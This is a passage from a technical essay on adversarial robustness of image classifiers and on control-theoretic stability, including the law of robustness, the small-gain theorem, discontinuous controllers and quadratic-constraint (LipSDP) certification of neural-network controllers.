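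- The labels contain noise with variance σ², which no rule could predict from the inputs.
- The function has p adjustable parameters of limited size, and its output depends smoothly on them.

If the function's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some gap g, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

L ≥ c (g/σ) √(nd/p),

where c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. An error below σ² means that the function has fitted some of the noise.

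To derive the law, suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1. In a concentrated distribution, a function with a small L stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). With p parameters there are only about e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

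MNIST has 60,000 training digits with 784 values each, so nd is about 47 million. Ignoring the factors c and g/σ, a function with 60,000 parameters, one per digit, needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. Lowering the constant to 1 takes about 47 million parameters. The bound is nearly the best possible. On a sphere, for example, a function can fit any labels smoothly by placing a small bump at each training point, which takes n(d + 1) parameters.

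Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. Because MNIST digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, they replace d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which gives only 560 million parameters for its 14 million pictures. The prediction is therefore too uncertain to guide the choice of a network.

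The assumption about concentration also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that, for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one lower limit on L that holds for bounded data of any distribution grows only as n^(1/d). For MNIST this is about 1.01, which is hardly an obstacle. The same paper reports that Das and colleagues have extended the law to the loss functions common in classification.

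The law applies only to networks that fit the noise, so stopping training early is one way to avoid it. It gives the minimum size such a network needs to be smooth, but a network of that size or larger may still not be smooth.

### Stripes too fine for a fixed network

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that for some tasks every ReLU network of a fixed size is inaccurate or unstable, although larger networks can be both accurate and stable. In these tasks the correct label depends only on the first input value. In one of them, inputs have label 0 if that value is between 1/2 and 1, label 1 if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, label 0 if it is between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. The labels form infinitely many stripes, which become narrower towards zero. Each of the other tasks stretches this pattern by a constant factor.

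Each stripe contains one possible data point, and points in narrower stripes are rarer. The second input value is 0 in every stripe with label 0 and a tiny positive number δ in every stripe with label 1. A small network can therefore label every point correctly by dividing the second value by δ, without using the stripes.

To define "unstable", one first chooses a size ε, as small as one likes, and a number of points q. The network is unstable if a single change smaller than ε to at most two input values makes its output wrong by at least 1/2 on at least q of the training and validation points, while the correct labels stay the same. Since δ can be chosen smaller than ε, an attacker can erase the clue in the second value, and the network then has to use the stripes.

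A fixed network can't read all of them. Along a line on which only the first value varies, a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. If its hidden layers have N₁, N₂ and so on neurons, there are at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… pieces. On each piece the output only rises, only falls or stays level, so it crosses 1/2 at most once and can't follow labels that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. With enough data, the occupied stripes far outnumber the pieces. The theorem requires the number of training and validation examples together to be at least

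C q^(3/2) [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2),

where C is a constant, and also at least C divided by the cube of the permitted probability of failure.

The stable network has one hidden layer, with a few neurons for each stripe that raise or lower the output at the stripe's edges. In the proof, the network's width grows with the square of the number of examples. The network gives the right answer everywhere within a certain distance of each data point, but this distance shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. No finite network classifies all the stripes correctly.

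The theorem is about what networks of a given size can represent, although Bastounis and colleagues present it as an explanation of why deep learning is unstable. The instability affects every network of that size, including networks that no training procedure would find. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and more data can't remove the instability. That is correct for these tasks when the network's size is fixed, but the theorem doesn't cover networks that are enlarged as the data grow.

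The theorem's conditions are also far from those of practical image sets. In the proof, C is about 4 million. To guarantee even one vulnerable point for a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, the theorem requires about 144 million examples, ten times as many as ImageNet has. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it requires about 4 trillion. The guaranteed number of vulnerable points also grows more slowly than the number of examples, so as a share of the examples it approaches zero.

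A sharper proof might reduce C, but stored pictures would still set a limit, because from about the sixteenth stripe onwards the stripes are narrower than one brightness step. In the paper's construction, about thirty neurons are enough for fifteen stripes. Photographs might alternate between categories just as finely along some direction that mixes many pixel values, but the paper doesn't argue that they do. The part of the theorem most relevant to photographs is the faint clue, which predicts the label perfectly but can be erased by an attacker. Bastounis and colleagues connect it with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments.

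### Whether training finds the stable rule

Robust classifiers can need more training data than merely accurate ones. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a linear classification problem with L-infinity attacks. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that each of 3,072 input values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 4.5. A simple learner reverses the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average as its weights. After one example, it labels about 99.6% of new inputs correctly, but only about 40% when an attacker can change each value by 0.3. After twenty examples, it labels nearly all inputs correctly even under attack. The noise in the weights hardly affects ordinary accuracy because it mostly cancels out in the weighted sum of the inputs, but an attacker can exploit every noisy weight.

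Real networks show a similar gap. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with changes of up to 0.031 per value. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on the training pictures but only 44% on new ones. The network was therefore large enough to label most of its training pictures robustly, but the rule it learned did not carry over well to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped somewhat. Combined with TRADES, a training method that penalises steep scores near the training pictures, it raised robust accuracy on new pictures from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data.

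Training can also move a network away from a perfect solution. For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues used a network whose neurons square their weighted sums, so that its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Trained on 50 million points, it found a perfect solution. Trained on one million, it got the lengths of most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. When they started training from a perfect solution, the network had adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, because training reduces the average loss and can do so while introducing errors on extremely rare points.

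*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on tasks where robust training takes much more computation than ordinary training. It also cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for some training problems, no algorithm is reliable. For any fixed network size, there are training sets on which a nearly optimal network exists, but any given algorithm, even a randomised one, fails almost half the time or more to compute that network's outputs to within about 1/4. The proof assumes that the algorithm can read each input to any desired accuracy, but not exactly. This matters when the label depends on whether a value is exactly zero or just above it. Pixel values in an image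 file are whole numbers, which a program can read exactly, so the theorem doesn't show that training on photographs must fail.

### What the theorems permit and forbid

Under these theorems, a classifier can label every CIFAR-10 picture correctly and keep those labels when each pixel value changes by up to 8/255. The robust radii can't be arbitrarily large, because the two closest training pictures of different classes are only 0.212 apart.

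The theorems show that no classifier can be stable if the classes spread through most of the space of pictures, and that none can be both stable and highly accurate if the label depends on many faint, overlapping clues. They also show that a small network can't fit noisy labels smoothly when the inputs are concentrated in the way Bubeck and Sellke assume, and that a ReLU network of fixed size can't follow ever finer stripes. Classes of photographs don't spread that widely, and nobody has shown that their labels depend on such clues. An engineer can avoid the two limits on network size by enlarging the network or, for noisy labels, by not fitting the noise. None of this guarantees that training on a realistic number of photographs will find a stable classifier.

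## What control theory asks of a system, and where it accepts jumps

A closed loop keeps running, so the effect of a small disturbance has time to grow or die away. Control engineers therefore distinguish several kinds of stability. Some are forms of continuity, and others allow jumps.

### One start, one future

A model of a moving system usually gives the rate of change of its state, dx/dt = f(x). To be useful for prediction, it should give one future for each starting state, and similar futures for similar starting states. Continuity of f does not guarantee this. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) gives the example dx/dt = √|x|. A state that starts at 0 can stay there forever, or it can stay until any time a and then grow as (t − a)²/4, so the equation has infinitely many solutions from the same starting state.

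If f has a Lipschitz constant L, two solutions with the same start can't separate. The distance between any two solutions grows at a rate of at most L times that distance, so after time t it is at most e^(Lt) times its initial value. If the initial distance is 0, it stays 0. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant that holds only near each state still guarantees a unique solution for at least a short time.

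The same bound gives continuous dependence on initial conditions, since over any fixed period a small enough difference at the start causes only a small difference at the end. But the bound is weak over long periods. With L = 1, a difference of 0.001 could grow to 22 after ten units of time.

### Staying near a point

Lyapunov stability requires closeness for all time. A resting state x* is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

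|x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

The definition of stability for an equilibrium x* is the definition of continuity with "at all later times" added. Asymptotic stability also requires every solution that starts near enough to x* to converge to it. *Refracting Filippov systems* (2026) uses both definitions for equations with jumps, where several solutions can start from the same point and all of them must meet the definition.

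Engineers can often prove that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* gives the example of a damped spring with position p and velocity v, where dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −p − v. The function V = 1.5p² + pv + v² is positive except at rest, and its rate of change along any motion is −(p² + v²), so V keeps falling until the spring is at rest. A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function.

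A system that settles when left alone may still diverge when disturbed. Sontag considers the plant dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, where u is the control. Choosing u = −2x/(x² + 1) gives dx/dt = −x, which settles at 0 from any starting point. But if a disturbance d adds to the control, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d. With d fixed at 1 and a start at 0, the state becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time.

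Input-to-state stability excludes this. It requires

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |d| so far),

where β shrinks to zero as time passes and γ is a continuous, increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The effect of the start fades, and a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect. In Sontag's example, subtracting a further x from the control is enough. The equation becomes dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, and for large x the cubic term outweighs any bounded disturbance.

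### Comparing two runs

Engineers also study a system by its inputs and outputs alone. Let ‖u‖ be the size of a whole input signal, the square root of the sum of its squared values over time, and let y be the output signal. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, define finite gain by

‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + κ,

where κ depends on the starting state and is zero for a start at rest. A system has finite incremental gain if any two runs satisfy

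‖y − y′‖ ≤ γ‖u − u′‖ + κ,

where κ is now zero if both runs start from the same state. Finite gain limits how large the output gets, and incremental gain limits how far two outputs can differ. For a map without memory, such as the score function of a classifier, the incremental gain is the L2 Lipschitz constant.

The distinction between boundedness and continuity is as old as the theory. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), Zames looked for conditions that ensure the "boundedness and continuity" of feedback systems. *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) identifies the first property with finite gain and the second with finite incremental gain.

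Contraction compares two runs that receive the same input but start from different states. In discrete time it requires

|x_t − x′_t| ≤ β αᵗ |x₀ − x′₀|, with α below 1,

so the runs draw together at a guaranteed rate. They needn't settle anywhere. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the example dx/dt = −x + eᵗ. Every solution grows without limit, yet the difference between any two of them shrinks as e^(−t).

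Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. In the simplest case, the ordinary distance between runs of a continuous-time system shrinks at a rate of at least α. If the disturbance is never larger than d, the long-term distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs is at most d/α. With a rate of 2 and disturbances up to 0.1, the bound is 0.05. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a general version, with an extra factor for systems in which only a specially weighted distance shrinks steadily.

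Comparing two runs suits learned controllers better than measuring the distance to a resting state. Barbara and colleagues argue that a learned controller has to work in a wide range of conditions, including some absent from its training, so stability around one known point isn't enough. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) add that the biases in a neural network can move the resting state or leave the system without one.

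### The small-gain theorem

Feedback can make two stable systems unstable together, because each one's output becomes the other's input. The small-gain theorem gives a simple condition that prevents this. Let the two systems have gains γ₁ and γ₂, and let the loop start at rest. The first system's input e is the sum of an outside disturbance d and the second system's output. A signal that goes once round the loop grows by a factor of at most γ₁γ₂, so

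‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + γ₁γ₂‖e‖.

If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, moving the last term to the left gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

What remains of the disturbance shrinks on each trip round the loop, and the remainders add up to a finite total. Subtracting ‖e‖ in this way is valid only if ‖e‖ is finite, so the proof uses the signals only up to a time T, and the resulting bound doesn't depend on T. The proof also assumes that the loop's equations have a solution.

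If γ₁ and γ₂ are incremental gains, the same argument applies to the differences between two runs. The loop is then continuous as well as bounded.

### A loop with one number

The theorem is easy to check on a system whose state is a single number x, which changes at each step according to

x_next = 0.5x + φ(x) + d.

Here d is a disturbance and φ is a component, perhaps a learned controller, of which the engineer knows only that its Lipschitz constant is 0.3. Take two runs whose states differ by e and whose disturbances never differ by more than D. After one step the states differ by at most 0.5e + 0.3e + D, or 0.8e + D. Repeating this calculation shows that after t steps they differ by at most

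0.8ᵗ e₀ + 5D,

where e₀ is the difference at the start. If the runs start 10 apart and D is 0.01, they are within 0.0501 of each other after 50 steps. The factor of 5 can't be improved, since φ(x) = 0.3x reaches it when the disturbances differ by exactly D at every step.

The small-gain theorem gives the same number. Without φ, the system enlarges differences by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The product of the two gains is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the gain of the whole loop is 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5.

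If the Lipschitz constant of φ is 0.6, the difference after one step may be as large as 1.1e + D, and the bound grows without limit. The product of the gains is 1.2, so the theorem doesn't apply. With φ(x) = 0.6x the loop is unstable. But with φ(x) = −0.6x the loop becomes x_next = −0.1x + d, and two runs end within about 1.11D of each other, closer than the theorem guaranteed with the smaller constant. The small-gain condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

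No test that uses only the Lipschitz constant could do better, because the two functions have the same constant. An engineer who also knows that the slope of φ lies between −0.6 and 0 can add 0.5 to get a total slope between −0.1 and 0.5. Two runs then always end within 2D of each other. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) notes that many stable feedback systems fail both the small-gain condition and passivity, the other classical condition.

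Now let φ jump from 0 for x < 1 to 0.3 for x ≥ 1. Two runs start at 0. The first disturbance is 1 in one run and 0.999999 in the other, and every later disturbance is 0.4 in both.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999999 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| In the long run | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The runs end 0.6 apart no matter how small the difference between their first disturbances, so the loop is not continuous and has no finite incremental gain. But φ(x) is never larger than 0.3|x|, so the small-gain theorem for ordinary gains still applies, and the state never exceeds five times the largest disturbance.

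Making φ continuous does not solve the problem if its slope is steep enough. If φ rises from 0 to 0.3 over the last billionth before 1, the same two runs still end 0.6 apart.

### Controllers that jump on purpose

Engineers deliberately build jumps into some controllers, despite the harm jumps can do. Thermostats switch cooling fully on or off. A bang-bang controller switches between the extreme values of its control to reach a target in the shortest time, like a driver who uses only full throttle and full brake. In sliding-mode control, the engineer chooses a surface in the space of states along which the system is easy to bring to rest. The controller pushes the state towards that surface from both sides, so its output jumps at the surface.

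A simple system shows the advantage of a controller that jumps. Let dx/dt = u + d, where the disturbance d stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and let the controller use u = −1 when x is positive and u = +1 when x is negative. The distance from 0 then falls at a rate of at least 0.5, so the state reaches 0 in finite time and stays there for any disturbance within those limits. With the smooth controller u = −x, a constant disturbance of 0.5 makes the state settle at 0.5 instead.

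This jump is harmless because of its direction. As x rises through 0, the velocity drops, so two states on opposite sides of 0 move towards each other. In the one-number loop φ jumps upwards, which drives nearby states apart. Cortés uses a one-sided version of the Lipschitz condition that captures the difference:

(f(x) − f(y))·(x − y) ≤ L|x − y|².

The one-sided Lipschitz condition limits how fast two states can separate but not how fast they can come together. The switching controller satisfies it even with L = 0, so its equation has exactly one solution from each starting state despite the jump. The function √|x| is continuous but doesn't satisfy the condition near 0 for any L, and the equation x′ = √|x| has infinitely many solutions starting from 0.

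Engineers have to decide what counts as a solution at the jump. In the undisturbed case, the velocity is −1 just above 0 and +1 just below, and neither value lets the state rest at 0. The usual remedy, due to Filippov, allows the velocity at the jump to be any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. These averages include 0, so the state can stay at 0. A real controller measures at intervals, so the state slightly overshoots the surface and the controller switches back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

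### Systems that no continuous controller can stabilise

For some systems the jump is unavoidable. Sontag's example is a shopping cart with position (x₁, x₂) and heading θ. Its wheels don't slip, so it can only roll in the direction it faces:

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂.

The controls are the driving speed u₁ and the turning rate u₂. The cart can reach any position and heading by turning, driving and turning back. But no continuous rule that sets u₁ and u₂ from the present state alone can bring it to rest at a target from all nearby states.

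This follows from a theorem of Roger Brockett. If a continuous rule of this kind stabilises a target, then states and controls arbitrarily close to those at the target must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity. This is because a system with such a rule has a Lyapunov function, and all velocities point inwards on the edge of a region where this function lies below some level. If we subtract the same tiny velocity p from the velocity at every state, the velocities on the edge still point inwards, so the altered motion never leaves the region. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the altered velocity is zero at some state in the region, and the original velocity there is exactly p.

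The cart fails this condition. Let the target heading be θ = 0, and let p point straight sideways. The forward part of p, u₁ cos θ, must then be zero. Since cos θ isn't zero near the target, u₁ must be zero. But then the sideways part, u₁ sin θ, is zero too.

Brockett's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Sontag also considers a simplified cart that can travel only along the horizontal axis or along circles tangent to it at the target. This system meets Brockett's condition, but a continuous rule still fails. The control has to be negative on the axis to the right of the target and positive on the axis to the left. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere on any path that connects the two sides and avoids the target, and a cart at that point never moves. Similarly, the label map had to jump along the blend of a cat and a dog because the ends of a connected path required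 different labels.

A control rule can get around this obstacle by depending on time as well as the state, or by jumping. Clarke, Ledyaev, Subbotin and Sontag proved that a jumping rule exists whenever some choice of controls, possibly different for each starting state, can bring the system to the target without large detours. To apply such a rule, the controller measures the state, holds its control constant for a short time, and measures again.

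The guarantee covers the system's state, while the control rule itself may jump. For any range of starting states and any tolerance ε, a controller that samples the state often enough brings it within ε of the target and limits how far it strays on the way. The proof uses an energy-like function that is continuous but may have kinks. Until the state is close to the target, this function decreases over each period of constant control, even if the control jumps between periods.

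### Measurement errors and hysteresis

A control rule that jumps is sensitive to measurement errors. Near a jump, a slightly wrong measurement may give a completely wrong control. If the rule is continuous, a small error changes the control only slightly, and the Lyapunov function still falls.

On one of Sontag's circles, the rule moves a cart clockwise if it is to the right of the top and counterclockwise if it is to the left. If the cart is slightly to the left but is measured as slightly to the right, it moves clockwise, back towards the top. If the measurements keep putting it on the wrong side, it stays near the top and chatters, switching direction again and again.

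Measuring less often solves this. Suppose the cart moves at speed 1 and its measured position along the circle is wrong by up to 0.01. If it keeps each direction for slightly longer than 0.02 units of time, even after a wrong turn it is more than 0.01 from the top when it measures again, so the new measurement gives the correct side. A wrong turn may take it down the other side, but both sides lead to the target. In general, Sontag shows that the sampling interval must be short enough for stability and long enough compared with the measurement errors.

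Continuity matters more here than the general theorem about jumping rules suggests. Sontag reports that, for systems in which the controls enter linearly, a jumping rule can withstand small measurement errors under arbitrarily fast sampling only if the system also has a rule that is continuous away from the target. The circles have no such continuous rule, so to withstand such errors their controller needs a minimum time between decisions or some memory of the last one.

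A thermostat uses a form of memory called hysteresis, switching on and off at different thresholds. Suppose that it starts cooling at 22 degrees and stops at 20, and that its sensor is wrong by up to 0.1 degrees. The room then has to cool by at least 1.8 degrees before cooling stops, which takes at least 18 minutes if the room can't cool faster than 0.1 degrees a minute. With a single threshold at 21, sensor noise could flip the switch at every measurement.

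A thermostat with hysteresis is still discontinuous. If two rooms are at almost the same temperature near 22 degrees, one may cool to 20 while the other stays just under 22. But both are guaranteed to remain between 19.9 and 22.1 degrees if the cooling is strong enough and acts at once, and that is enough to keep a room comfortable.

Control engineers want a system's state to stay in a safe region and approach its target despite disturbances. This is often easiest to prove when the system is continuous, but continuity is not always necessary. When engineers allow jumps, they rely on a decreasing Lyapunov function, a region that the state can't leave, or a minimum time between switches.

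### What a classifier lacks

A classifier also has to jump, but it has none of the three substitutes. When the thermostat makes a wrong decision, the temperature changes, and the next measurement shows it. In the one-number loop with a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, less than 1% of a single disturbance's effect remains after 21 steps. A classifier labels a photograph only once, so no later measurement corrects a wrong label, and hysteresis can't be used because there is no earlier label to keep.

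Control guarantees also depend on a model. The bound of 5D holds for every φ with a Lipschitz constant up to 0.3, but it assumes that the other coefficient is exactly 0.5. If the engineer knows only that this coefficient lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation gives 10D. If it could be 0.75, there is no bound. An engineer can measure such a coefficient and base D on the strength of gusts or the accuracy of a sensor. Researchers chose the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to a pixel value without such a physical basis, as a rough stand-in for changes that people don't notice.

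The largest difference is that control theory's guarantees concern conditions that can be stated mathematically. An engineer can prove that the temperature of a modelled room stays between 19.9 and 22.1 degrees, because that is a condition on a number. Nobody has a formula for the set of photographs that show a cat, so an engineer can't prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Certificates cover only whether a label stays the same, not whether it is correct. To check correctness, engineers have to rely on test photographs, which give an error rate only for pictures collected in the same way.

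## Quadratic constraints: one method for bounding a network and for proving a loop stable

In the one-number loop, a Lipschitz constant of 0.6 for the component φ was too large to prove stability, but knowing that the slope of φ lay between −0.6 and 0 made a proof possible. A neural network consists largely of components with known slopes, because ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. Control engineers already had a method for using this kind of knowledge about parts such as motors with limited torque. They replace each nonlinear component with a quadratic inequality that it always satisfies, called a quadratic constraint, and have a computer search for a proof that relies only on the inequalities.

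### One inequality per neuron

Suppose that the input of a ReLU changes by v and its output by w. The output moves in the same direction as the input or not at all, and it never moves farther. One inequality expresses both facts:

w(v − w) ≥ 0.

If v is 2, for example, w can be anything from 0 to 2. The inequality also holds for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, and for any other function whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

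Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used these inequalities to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network. They call the method LipSDP. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose weight matrices are W⁰ and W¹. If the input changes by r, the inputs of the neurons change by v = W⁰r, their outputs change by some list w, and the scores change by W¹w. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

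|W¹w|² + 2 Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ ρ|r|²

for every r and every w, including lists w that the network could never produce. For the changes it can produce, the sum is zero or positive. Dropping it leaves |W¹w|² ≤ ρ|r|², so the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ.

Both sides are quadratic in r and w, so the requirement holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns ρ and λᵢ enter this matrix linearly, so the set of acceptable values is convex. Semidefinite programming, a standard technique, can then find the smallest ρ.

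### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use a network with one input and two neurons. With ReLU in place of their tanh, and a different final constant, it is

f(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1.

This function returns −x, limited to the range from −1 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a bound of 2, since each layer can stretch a change by a factor of √2.

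For LipSDP, let d be the change in the input of both neurons, which has the same size as the change in x. Let a and b be the changes in their outputs, so that f changes by a − b. With both weights λ equal to 1,

(a − b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b) = d² − (a + b − d)².

The right side is at most d², and the two added terms on the left are never negative, so (a − b)² ≤ d². The bound is therefore 1, which is exact. Halving the bound from 2 to 1 doubles every certificate computed from it. The product of norms is too large because the second layer stretches a change most when a and b have opposite signs, which never happens when the inputs of the two neurons change by the same amount.

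The method doesn't always do so well. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1, but LipSDP can't give a bound below 2, which is also the product of norms. The inequalities describe each neuron separately, so they don't include the fact that one neuron is off whenever the other is on. They allow both to respond fully to the same change in x, which would move the output by twice that change.

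Fazlyab and colleagues added inequalities for pairs of neurons to try to capture relations between them, but Pauli and colleagues showed that these inequalities are false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input rises more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. The pair inequality rules this out. Applied to the two-neuron network f, it would wrongly imply that the output never changes. The versions of LipSDP with one weight per neuron or one per layer, which don't use the pair inequalities, are correct.

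The LipSDP bound also depends on the assumed range of slopes. Fazlyab and colleagues list slopes from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, another S-shaped activation function, but Luo and colleagues prove that its slope never exceeds 1/4. For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound four times as large.

### What the computation costs

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every neuron, so computation time grows quickly with the size of the network. With one weight per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in 12 minutes, but they had to split it into pieces of five layers and multiply the pieces' bounds. This brings back some of the slack that LipSDP is meant to remove. AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons, thirteen times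 as many as that 500-layer network.

Since each layer is connected only to its neighbours, most entries of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this to split the matrix condition into smaller ones that give identical bounds. Wang and colleagues review two other approaches, ECLipsE and EP-LipSDP. ECLipsE solves a small problem for each layer in turn, so its memory use doesn't grow with depth. Its faster variants replace the small problems with formulas but usually give a looser bound. EP-LipSDP keeps the best LipSDP bound but restates the problem so that simpler algorithms, which need much less memory, can solve it. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than multiplying layer norms.

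### A network as the controller

High average scores in simulation are weak evidence that a learned controller is stable. Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied controllers for two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Controllers that scored well on average still produced some motions that stayed far from the target for a long time. The researchers proved that these motions exist, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, and for one deep network they proved that a motion repeats forever. Bad motions were more common under short formulas fitted to the networks than under the networks themselves.

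Quadratic constraints can exclude such motions. Let the plant be x_next = Ax + Bu, where x is now a list of numbers and the network sets the control u from x. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, and the usual choice is V = eᵀPe, where e is the difference between two runs and P is a matrix to be found. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) uses the same V with e measured from a resting state. The computer looks for P and for neuron weights λᵢ such that

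V(next step) + Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ ρV(now), with ρ below 1.

This is the same argument as in LipSDP. The sum is never negative for the real network, so V shrinks by at least the factor ρ at every step. For any fixed ρ, the unknowns again enter linearly.

A controller with one neuron is enough to show the gain over the small-gain theorem. Take the loop

x_next = 0.5x − 0.6 ReLU(x) + d,

in which the controller pushes back only when x is positive. The product of the gains is again 1.2, so the small-gain theorem doesn't apply. Now let two runs with the same disturbance differ by e, and let w be the difference between the outputs of the ReLU. With V = e² and a neuron weight of 0.6,

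(0.5e − 0.6w)² + 0.6w(e − w) = 0.25e² − 0.24w².

The squared difference between the runs therefore falls to at most a quarter of its previous value at each step, so the difference itself shrinks at least as fast as 0.5ᵗ.

To bound the effect of disturbances, engineers change the right side of the condition. They require at each step that

V(next step) − V(now) + Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ γ|Δd|² − |Δy|²,

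where Δd and Δy are the differences between the disturbances and between the outputs of the two runs. When one adds up these inequalities over time, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last. What remains shows that the incremental gain from d to y is at most √γ. In the one-neuron loop, with x as the output, V = 2e² and a neuron weight of 2.4 prove a gain of 2. No smaller value is possible, because the controller does nothing while x is negative.

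### Components with memory

Some parts of a plant violate any such inequality at individual moments. A thruster that responds one step late may still be firing when its command is already zero. But if it starts at rest, the sum of its squared outputs up to any time never exceeds the sum of its squared commands. An inequality like this, which holds for sums over time, is called an integral quadratic constraint. Often the signals first pass through a filter, which can make the constraint stricter for slow changes than for fast ones, or the reverse. The constraint fits into the same proof because the argument for the gain already uses sums over time.

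Engineers use integral quadratic constraints for parts they can't model exactly, such as delays and actuators of uncertain strength. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) combined these constraints with constraints on the neurons to get guarantees for a whole family of plants.

### Loops with thousands of layers

Like LipSDP, the matrix condition for a loop becomes large because it includes every neuron. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues published a way to reduce its size by splitting it into one part for the plant and one for the network, linked by three auxiliary matrices. With the simplest form of these matrices, the network enters the plant's part only through its Lipschitz bound, and the result is the incremental small-gain theorem. More general matrices keep information about which directions in the state affect the network's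 output. A fast Lipschitz method handles all but the last layer, and the size of the remaining matrix condition depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth. The algorithm then improves the auxiliary matrices in up to ten rounds.

They tested this on a plant with five state variables and an uncertain component, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. The table gives the best bound on the incremental gain proved with each approach on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Each column is for a different network, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

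| Approach | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix condition | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced condition | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 7.72 |
| Small gain | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | 10.29 |

Where the full condition is solvable, the reduced one comes within 3% of it, while the small-gain bounds are 20% to 32% higher.

The more realistic test involves a 12 kg spacecraft docking with another. A conventional controller steers it, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. Each thruster's force may be up to 5% above or below the commanded value. The proved upper bound on the gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity was 1.15 with the full condition, 1.23 with the reduced one and 1.79 with small gain. Since the true gain is at most 1.15, the small-gain bound, which summarises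 the network by a single number, is at least 56% too high.

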